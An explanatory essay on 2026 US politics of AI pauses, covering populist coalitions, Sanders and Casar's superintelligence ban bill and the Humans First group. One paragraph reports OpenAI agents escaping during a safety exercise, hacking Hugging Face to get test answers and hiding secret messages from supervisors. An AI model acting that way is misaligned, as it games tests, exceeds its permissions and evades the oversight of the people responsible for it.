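*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* expects the national security establishment to prevent a halt that binds only America. It predicts that the president would veto such a halt or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht replied in the comments that this requires a movement strong enough to push a pause through Congress but too weak to stop security officials from delaying it for years. Another commenter pointed out that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill already included a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, though this counts against Leicht only if the clause would survive negotiation.

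Transformer's essay answers that extinction is already last on the public's list, so safety advocates who join a coalition have little influence to lose. McCoy goes further and denies that these are separate causes. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" and blames them all on unaccountable investors and executives who are trying to concentrate power. If he is right, the coalition has a common enemy, but its members may still need different remedies, because a government that took control of the companies could go on to build superintelligence itself.

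Leicht offered a sharper version of this objection in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. If unemployment reached 10%, he said, voters would want AI out of workplaces, and a law could remove it from them while companies kept developing better models privately. People who fear losing control of superintelligence would then still face most of the danger, without the benefits of AI.

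Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, which its editor Shakeel Hashim wrote in early April 2026, found signs that Leicht was right about the balance of power. Hashim called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he presented the data-centre bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. But Hashim also thought that populism might be the only way to get extinction onto the agenda. One of his readers suggested that safety advocates trade favours with the populist left. The reader argued that Sanders had taken up environmental complaints that safety advocates consider unimportant, and that this had earned him the trust to talk about extinction without seeming to advertise the companies' products.

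Leicht argues that a senator who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares less about their votes than about the many other people who may feel the same. If a donor recruited the 5,000, the senator learns much less about everyone else. Leicht believes that 99 senators voted to strip the moratorium on state laws from a bill in 2025 because they thought the opposition was genuine. If donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have called it astroturfing, which means passing off an organised, funded campaign as a spontaneous one. He fears that officials would then also dismiss people whom nobody had recruited.

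The usual reply is that a vote counts the same whoever inspired it. Senators can also learn about general opinion from polls instead of guessing from the number of phone calls. This weakens Leicht's claim for an issue on which polls are already lopsided, though polls are a poor guide to how many people will base their vote on it. But a campaign can lose allies if its sponsors are hidden. Hashim's newsletter noted that several child safety groups had quit an AI coalition when they realised that OpenAI was funding it.

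The claim about blame depends on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups help or harm its moderate ones. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates as long as others can tell the two apart. He doubts that anyone would in this case, because few people know the field and the same donors may pay for both. In March 2026 he added that the pause campaign had no moderates to help. Centrist Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the data-centre bill outright instead of proposing a milder one. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that arguing for a pause can also raise awareness of the danger and so build support for quite different policies.

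Each side can point to Sherman's career as an example. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. An expert organisation had to answer for a campaigner's words, as Leicht would predict, but it also cut ties with him quickly and publicly.

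On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's essay argues that organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced comparable violence against oil executives. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners seldom claim that a few named men may kill everyone within years, and a campaign that combines warnings of extinction with populist blame comes close to claiming that.

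Leicht instead proposes narrow groups, each speaking for people with a direct stake in one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers on automation or artists on copyright. He argues that such groups would be hard to redirect toward other grievances, and that their mistakes would do less harm to safety experts because hardly anyone would associate the groups with the experts. McCoy also wants to start with the people AI affects most, because they will fight hardest. Leicht and McCoy disagree on whether safety advocates should openly join those people in one movement.

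Leicht wants a series of modest rules, and narrow groups would suit that goal better than they would suit a ban. An artists' group that wins on copyright has no reason to use its influence on superintelligence. If safety donors quietly funded the groups, opponents could accuse them of astroturfing too.

### The case against talking about superintelligence at all

James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, distrusts the AI companies as much as any populist does. But O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that campaigners who warn about superintelligence are helping them. His argument has three premises:

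9. Warnings about superintelligence make the companies that issue them look indispensable.
10. Attention to hypothetical systems draws attention and regulation away from harms that existing systems cause.
11. Talk of an inevitable and urgent danger persuades citizens to leave decisions to technologists.

In support of the first, O'Sullivan observes that Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology they warn about. A company that may be making humanity's last invention can ask investors for enormous sums and ask governments to trust it with the danger. Evidence for this would be investment rising, or officials giving the companies more say over the rules, when warnings become more prominent. But a ban would take away everything the companies supposedly gain, and the heads of the leading companies declined to sign the 2025 statement. O'Sullivan could answer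 that investors may still take a call for a ban as proof that the product is powerful.

His evidence for the second premise includes warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by software and content moderators traumatized while helping AI learn to filter violent material. He contrasts the neglect of these workers with the attention governments have paid to future models, as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put its strictest requirements on developers of the largest systems. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is weak evidence about the present. The premise would be stronger if legislators spent less time on workplace surveillance or biased software whenever superintelligence was in the news, and weaker if bills on both subjects advanced together with the same sponsors. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues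 that the same actors are responsible for the harms of advanced AI under most plausible accounts of how those harms arise, which suggests why the bills might advance together.

The third premise fits the companies' rhetoric better than it fits a campaign for prohibition, which assumes that people can stop the technology. Researchers could test it by measuring whether hearing calls for a ban makes people more or less willing to let experts decide. O'Sullivan's own remedies overlap with the campaigners'. Besides citizens' assemblies, worker participation and public ownership of computing power, he suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. He thinks these measures make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives.

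He would therefore keep much of the conflict between citizens and a corporate elite but drop the warning about superintelligence. If Leicht is right about the audience, that would be easier than keeping both. Leicht observes in *Seductive Salience* that the people most inclined to criticise AI are often also the most inclined to think it a scam. People who believe technology billionaires are selling an overrated product have little reason to support banning a version of it that could overpower humanity.

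### How far opinions moved in 2026

Leicht still wrote in late April that a popular campaign for a pause "seems doomed to fail". But he stopped writing as if safety advocates could prevent an anti-AI movement by declining to build one. In his comments on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he agreed that the movement would happen either way and objected only to attaching the risk of extinction to it. By the end of April he also thought populism could be useful. He expected that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, would need public anger behind them, and that the threat of worse to come might persuade companies to compromise early.

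His position shifted a little further in the ChinaTalk interview, in the months before the November midterms. In March he had expected moderates to attack the halt on data centres as an easy way to look sensible. Now he thought some of them could join a coalition to slow construction. He also saw a possible "good version" of a coordinated slowdown, in which companies would shift some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He still thought no government would pass an indefinite pause, because it would crash the stock market.

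Some on the other side had made a larger change, beginning before 2026. Transformer's essay describes how Yudkowsky, Soares and their circle turned to public campaigning after long treating persuading the public as a distraction. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the next month.

The exchange over *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* left one disagreement unresolved. Leicht fears that safety advocates have enough influence to discredit their own cause by joining the movement, but not enough to steer it towards a treaty. The reply considers that combination unlikely. It expects the fear of extinction to spread among voters and policymakers, and if that happens, people who hold it will no longer have less influence than the rest of the movement.

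## What do the left-wing and right-wing campaigns say and ask for?

By September 2026, a version of the alliance that Leicht had warned against had appeared, at least at a conference in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke there one after the other and both attacked technology oligarchs, but they agreed much less on what the government should do. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have written their demands into bills. The right's demands are harder to determine because Bannon holds no office and makes his case in speeches and on his programme *War Room*.

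### Both wings blame the oligarchs

Casar is one of the few politicians to claim the populist label. In an interview quoted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), he said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists". He said working people know in their gut that AI will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires" while leaving millions of Americans poorer, less safe and less free. Bannon told the September conference that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

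Sanders has been more specific about who the oligarchs are. The summary of his March bill to halt data-centre construction, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), calls Elon Musk "the wealthiest person alive" and puts his fortune at $826.6 billion. It then cites him as an authority on the danger, noting that he has said AI will replace all jobs and has compared it to "summoning the demon". It also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

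An executive's warning is useful to a populist campaign because people seldom volunteer that their product is dangerous, so listeners can believe it without trusting scientists or politicians. O'Sullivan, however, thinks such warnings help the companies raise money and gain influence, which would make them more like advertising than admissions. Voters who accept that the billionaires are self-serving therefore have some reason to doubt their warnings too.

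Sanders and Casar used the same method when they announced their superintelligence bill on 3 September. The press release from Sanders's office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. The quoted promises support a temporary pause, but none is a promise never to build superintelligence.

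### Who is harmed, and how

Sanders says workers, parents, teachers, artists, scientists and communities should decide the future of AI. He also speaks of people throughout the world, while Bannon speaks of American citizens. In Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's terms, Sanders mostly defends the common people and Bannon the nation. Left-wing populism about AI need not be hostile to experts, since Sanders counts scientists among the people.

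The left's complaints range widely. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected to immigration officers using AI for surveillance, to sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and to data centres that push up electricity bills. Sanders has also complained of lost jobs, lost privacy and damage to mental health. Some of these complaints would appeal to conservatives, but Bannon's followers, who mostly want more deportations, are unlikely to mind the surveillance of immigrants.

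By September the left's main example was an accident at OpenAI. According to Sanders's office, the public learned in July that more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. One message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment. The press release left out both facts. Cheating on a test is a less alarming motive than rebellion, but the incident is still worrying because the agents hid what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that their supervisors had forbidden it.

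Campaigners on the right often describe the harm as spiritual. Joe Allen, who has covered transhumanism for *War Room*, published the book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in 2023. Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Allen treats it as a rival religion whose believers include some of the people building AI. The religious leaders who asked Max Tegmark why they should help atheists build a new god made a similar complaint.

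Someone who thinks that building a superintelligence would be idolatry would reliably support a permanent ban, because even a perfectly obedient machine might become an idol. The 2025 statement's promise to reconsider once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe would matter little to this supporter, though it could satisfy someone who fears losing control of the machine.

Conservatives also accuse technology companies of censorship and, more recently, of building chatbots with a liberal bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying what he called "woke" AI. That complaint adds to the right's distrust of the companies, but the natural remedy is to train chatbots differently. It could even turn conservatives against a ban if they suspected that a federal department with power over AI would also censor.

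### Data centres and public ownership

Opposition to data centres is the closest the two wings come to a shared practical demand, and Axios reported that Sanders and Bannon had united over it. According to Dahlkamp and Brugger, Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a national halt. When he and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March 2026, more than 100 communities had already passed moratoriums and 12 states were considering their own.

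The bill would stop construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, as its full title explains in the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reported that the sponsors wanted to buy time for strong federal rules. Those rules would have to meet three conditions:

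- AI must be safe and effective, so that companies cannot release products that threaten families' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains.
- AI must not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

These conditions are poorly suited to preventing superintelligence. Even if researchers solved the control problem, the moratorium would continue until Congress also settled wages and power bills. Meanwhile, companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres. Limited computing power might slow them down considerably, but the moratorium as announced would not forbid them to build superintelligence.

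Sanders next proposed public ownership, introducing a bill on 18 June to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and place it in a national fund. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Congress would supply a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would nominate members from it, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have to separate the two.

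The estimated $7 trillion in stock would support an annual dividend of 5%, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Sanders's office said the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell, but a fund that owns half a company bears half of any fall in its value. The office's claim is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

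The fund could help or hinder a ban. A commission with half the votes might be able to stop a company from training a dangerous system, and Sanders said the American people needed the ability to slow AI down. But the dividend would give every household a reason to want AI companies to grow. Sanders's office suggested that rapid growth could eventually pay for health care, education and housing. If a government had promised those benefits, prohibiting the product investors expected to be the most profitable would be expensive.

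The dividend could also split the coalition. According to Tegmark, Bannon and Sanders both feared that AI would leave workers dependent on handouts. Sanders can argue that a dividend is income from property, like the payments Alaskans receive from their state's oil fund. But a worker who had lost a job to AI might see little difference between a dividend and a handout.

### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

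The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement, launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, giving both wings a common platform. Curi summarizes the declaration as calling for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. These principles apply to a hiring algorithm or a child's chatbot as well as to superintelligence, so people with different worries can endorse them. They can also interpret them differently. On concentrations of power, a socialist will think of billionaires, and a conservative may also think of the federal government.

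On 15 September the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, whose programme included progressives, AI safety advocates and Bannon. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue and was "as American as apple pie". He said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and he called Trump's "ignorance" of AI "truly embarrassing". He also challenged the heads of AI companies to stop funding political committees that target candidates who favour strong rules.

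Bannon spoke next and also asked for tougher restrictions, but he began with China. He wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party. Curi found that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but much less on what those should be. Casar, whose bill was due the following week, nevertheless thought advocates were "closer than ever to breaking the dam".

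The event was good evidence that hostility to the companies could bring the two men to the same venue, but weaker evidence that people on the right support a legal ban. Bannon had signed the 2025 statement, but on stage he called for measures to stop China from obtaining American technology, which the United States could adopt while racing to build superintelligence first.

### What each wing wants from China

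At the Assembly, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. A week later, when Xi was visiting Washington, Sanders urged the two leaders to ban superintelligence as well. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported Sanders as saying that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with a communist, Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders thought "we can do that again now".

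The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 is a well-chosen example for persuading Republicans, though the comparison has limits. Inspectors under that treaty could count missiles and watch the factories that had made them. Inspectors could also find a large AI data centre, but they would have more trouble working out what was running inside it. They might also miss progress that came from better methods rather than more computers.

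Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology. "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology," he told the Assembly. Denying China chips might slow its developers, but it would not force them to stop. People who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable no matter who built it would still need China to agree not to build it.

The two campaigns differ less in the bills than in the speeches. The data-centre bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to any country without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment, and the summary of Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill also mentions export controls. Sanders and Bannon would both withhold chips from China today. Sanders would resume sales if China adopted adequate rules, so he could use the chips to bargain, but Bannon offered no such terms.

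They also differ on what the United States should do before there is an international agreement. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international one. His bill would start the pause anyway and instruct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Leicht feared a similar sequence, in which a domestic halt comes first and a treaty comes later or never.

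In a March press release, Sanders's office cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei as evidence that a pause was reasonable. It noted that Hassabis would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and that Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Neither endorsed a halt that America would begin alone, which is what both of Sanders's bills propose.

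Some Democrats ask for less. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His phrase is a reason to doubt that right-wing populists will favour a treaty, because a nationalist can cast international regulators as the elite and American AI companies as champions of the people.

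### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. In between, they seem to have raised the threshold for superintelligence. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, read the introduced text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which would exclude systems that only match it. Even the higher threshold is well below that of the 2025 statement.

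The bill's other test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how well it performs at other tasks. The early summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. The summary also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to have the forbidden abilities, so a developer could not avoid the ban by switching those abilities off before release.

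**Precursor traits.** The widest part of the ban concerns systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the six on the bill's list, and the ban includes deployment inside a company. The list includes the capacity to:

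- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify the system's own functions

The word "possess" matters because many AI models can be downloaded. A university or hobbyist with a copy of a model that could deceive people would be in breach, just like the company that trained it.

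The bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. According to Stan, its official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The European Union uses the same figure in its AI Act to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Leicht had already given a limit at this level as an example of an outdated demand. The list of precursor traits partly makes up for the outdated limit by covering systems with dangerous abilities, whatever their size.

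The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend on who controls the department's budget and appointments. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely, perhaps by accident, by refusing to fund the department. A president who favoured the industry could shorten it by quickly staffing the department with people who would write lenient rules.

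After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before any public release. The department would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar defended compulsory rules by saying that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk, and that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

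Under the proposed penalties, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company or revoking its right to operate.

The ban on superintelligence, unlike the pause, is permanent. The bill omits the 2025 statement's provision for lifting the prohibition after scientific consensus and public consent, although a later Congress could repeal the ban. Dean Ball's main worry about the statement was who would be allowed to do the research needed to satisfy the scientists, and that no longer applies. His other complaint, that legislators would define superintelligence badly, applies just as much to the bill.

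Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the bill's sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. It had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

### Would the bill outlaw AI that people already use?

In a November article for Reason, Del Schlangen argued that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do instead of for harm the systems had done. He noted that the sponsors had said current models have two of the abilities the bill lists, automating research and hacking into computers. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the bill has no such qualification for automating research.

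Sanders and Casar have given conflicting impressions of whether they want to ban existing AI models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced", which implies that current products could stay. But in the 3 September press release, Casar described existing models as so powerful that nobody can properly control them, then called for an immediate ban on "AI systems too powerful to control", which, taken literally, would include the best models of 2026.

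If that was the intention, Schlangen has described the bill correctly and the sponsors need only defend it. They could say that a system which helps terrorists design a virus is dangerous now, whether or not it ever leads to superintelligence. If not, the sponsors either exaggerated what current models can do or wrote the list too broadly. Since the department would have the power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, one compromise would be to let companies repair existing models instead of destroying them. The bill would need to give companies time to do so, because a ban on possession would otherwise make them criminals during the repairs.

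Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher could fall under suspicion for an ability that nobody had planned. The sponsors could reasonably answer that hardly anyone sets out to build a machine that will disempower humanity, so a law that punished only intentional violations would fail to cover the accidents it was meant to prevent.

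According to the article, the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. That became more important in November, when Casar proposed a separate ban on recursive self-improvement.

### Did the demand drift away from superintelligence?

Leicht predicted that stronger grievances would take over a popular campaign against AI. Four proposals that Sanders and Casar made in 2026 provide a rough test of that prediction.

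| Date | Proposal | Main demand | Place of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25 March** | Data Center Moratorium Act | No new AI data centres until Congress protects the public | One danger among many, though a draft repeated the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition |
| **18 June** | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half the stock of the largest AI companies | Absent from the announcement |
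| **23 September** | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | The main subject |
| **November** | Casar's "skinny bill" | A ban on recursive self-improvement | A target indirectly, through one way of building it |

Compared with the 2025 statement, the March and June proposals look like goal drift. The demand moved from a specific future technology to construction sites and then to ownership, both of which matter to many people who never think about superintelligence, before moving back in September. Sanders was more consistent in his speeches than in his bills, because he was already warning in March about a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". In June, however, he put jobs, privacy and mental health first and mentioned the "fate of humanity" only in his closing remarks.

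Popularity does not explain Sanders's return to superintelligence very well. In a poll cited by Cappelletti, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. If Sanders had simply been following his supporters, he would have had good reason to stay with data centres. But by September he could tell a more frightening story than one about electricity bills. Dahlkamp and Brugger linked his bill that month to a series of cyberattacks carried out with AI, and his office cited similar incidents when it announced the bill.

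Sanders's new demands don't show that Leicht was wrong. Sanders didn't withdraw the old ones, so supporters can still choose to push for the data-centre halt and the wealth fund. He is also only one senator, with a long record of opposing billionaires and unusual freedom to choose his subjects. Other parts of the movement went the opposite way, including Humans First, the advocacy group where Alex McCoy works, which turned to data centres. Leicht's prediction was also about bargaining, and a bill that is not going to pass doesn't show what its sponsors would give up, because they can ask for everything at once.

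Casar's November proposal comes closest to showing which demands take priority, because he was trying to identify something that might pass. A day after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He left out jobs, data centres and public ownership, and chose the part of the September bill that matters most to researchers who fear losing control of AI. This quick response from a self-described populist is some evidence against Leicht's doubt that a popular campaign could keep up with technical change. But Casar is a legislator with staff to read such reports, and he did not have to persuade millions of members to follow him.

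A ban on recursive self-improvement would be narrower than one on superintelligence, because companies could still try to reach superintelligence more slowly, with human researchers and more computing power. The proposal also has the drafting problem that Schlangen identified. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill. The closest clause in that bill covers automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and the sponsors had already said that existing models could automate AI research.

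## Is the movement grassroots, or was it organised by AI safety groups?

Humans First, the advocacy group that turned to data centres in 2026, describes itself as a grassroots conservative organisation. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and its opponents accuse it of astroturfing. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) retells the story that Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas coined the word in 1985, when he received a pile of letters against a tax increase on alcohol and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. Astroturfing requires a hidden sponsor, so a campaign can take a rich donor's money without astroturfing if it discloses the source.

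### How Humans First began

The idea came partly from Joe Allen, a writer on transhumanism who used to appear on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the group to talks that Allen says he began in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Allen has never believed that AI will bring collective ruin, but he thought the warning from people who do was strong enough to build a movement on, even if they exaggerated.

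In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague at the Center, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organisation in California. The Center also lent it money, which it was supposed to repay after raising donations. Center staff asked around for someone to lead the conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer, whom he knew as a fellow veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had run Tea Party bus tours and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

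The group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement, with Kremer leading its right wing and Alex McCoy its left. Its first town halls were in Florida, where it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights. Spitfire News went to a later town hall in a Manhattan church. Three organisers with left-wing backgrounds addressed more than fifty mostly liberal New Yorkers there, while Allen sat in a back corner. The organisers wanted politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies.

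The alliance broke up a month later. Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", chaired by Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer explained that the left and the right use different words and work in different ways. In Transformer's view, conservative criticism of the group's origins also played a significant role. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, quit. McCoy helped turn the left-wing coalition into a separate organisation and then quit too.

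### From vetting AI models to a bus tour

In May the new group Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. The letter used populist language to make a demand close to what many AI safety groups want.

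By June the group was targeting data centres instead. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for rallies on 18 July in at least 13 places. Kremer compared the gap between elites and the Republican base to the one that had produced the Tea Party. Three days before the protests, *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) reported that rallies were planned in 37 states, with at least 18 in Texas.

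The "Data Center Revolt" bus tour came next. Kremer justified it by arguing that Big Tech makes local residents pay for its infrastructure without giving them a say (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). The tour ran through states with close midterm races. This was awkward for Republicans because Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee and Trump supports data centres (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). The tour stopped in Illinois in late September (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). About a week later it reached Utah, where Kylie Kremer of Humans First posed with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a planned data centre nearby (KSL, *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*).

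In October the group published its "America First AI Policy", which called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Some AI safety groups have long wanted export controls on chips, but visa restrictions reflect Trump's politics more than worries about superintelligence. This suggests that Kremer's side, not the Center, now chooses the demands.

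### The charge

The Washington Examiner asked in May whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Many effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, now work on AI safety. The newspaper cited a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, that effective altruists had put $5.9 billion into politics, grants and lobbying over six years and had hired Republican lobbyists as "cover".

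In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel called Humans First a "censorship vehicle". He argued that progressive institutions would write and enforce any safety rules the group won, and would use them to control what AI may say. In the Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien pointed to organisers who came from left-wing climate activism and from efforts to elect Kamala Harris. Berrien also reported that the group used Action Network, an online organising platform for progressive causes. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, had found this in the group's privacy policy, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the discovery "concerning".

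In July, Curtis (2026) extended the accusation to the whole conservative revolt against data centres in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. By the end of October, Wang (2026) had alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that there was a "premeditated effort", run through political committees, charities and research groups, to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

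Other opponents think Humans First is dangerous because it has real popular support. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the industry's Leading the Future super PAC, compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille. He told Transformer that nobody was better at "rallying people to extreme causes", which, if true, means she has little need to fake support.

### Money, staff and motives

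| | **Documented** | **Inferred by critics** |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group, and the Center incubated it. | The Center still directs it. |
| **Money** | The Center made a loan, which Humans First had not repaid by August. | The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is paying for the campaign. |
| **Staff** | Several organisers in March came from the left. Many of the people hired after April came from Trump's campaigns or movement. | The conservatism is a disguise. |
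| **Aims** | The group wants the government to vet powerful models and opposes the unchecked spread of data centres. | It wants to censor AI. |

The link to Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation he backs. Transformer reports that it gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and The Dossier puts the total above $12 million. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years and that Humans First had taken none from him. The grants in Transformer's total were between two and three and a half years old when she spoke. They may well have helped the Center afford a loan, but nobody has shown that Moskovitz chose to back Humans First or knew about it. The $5.9 billion figure is even weaker evidence of his involvement, because it is an estimate of a whole movement's spending.

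Kremer also said that Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined. That may be formally true, but the Center's staff had helped look for someone to fill her job.

The evidence about staff is mostly out of date. The organisers Berrien described belonged to the original group, which had two wings and was open about one of them being on the left. Berrien treated the word "nonpartisan" as a retreat from the America First label, but the group had called itself nonpartisan in March, before it adopted that label in April.

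Schachtel's claim about censorship has the least evidence. He infers the motive from what he thinks effective altruists mean by "harm", not from anything Humans First has proposed. Others suspect the group of serving Anthropic, which has close ties to effective altruism and has Moskovitz as an investor. But the group named Anthropic among the companies whose money it wanted politicians to refuse.

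Humans First has acknowledged who started it but has been secretive about the amount of its funding, which is a weakness for a campaign whose chair says the technology companies have "bought off everybody". When asked, an organiser at the Manhattan town hall told Spitfire News that the Center had incubated the group. The Dossier complained that the founders' names were missing from the group's website. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and Humans First did not answer a question about other funders.

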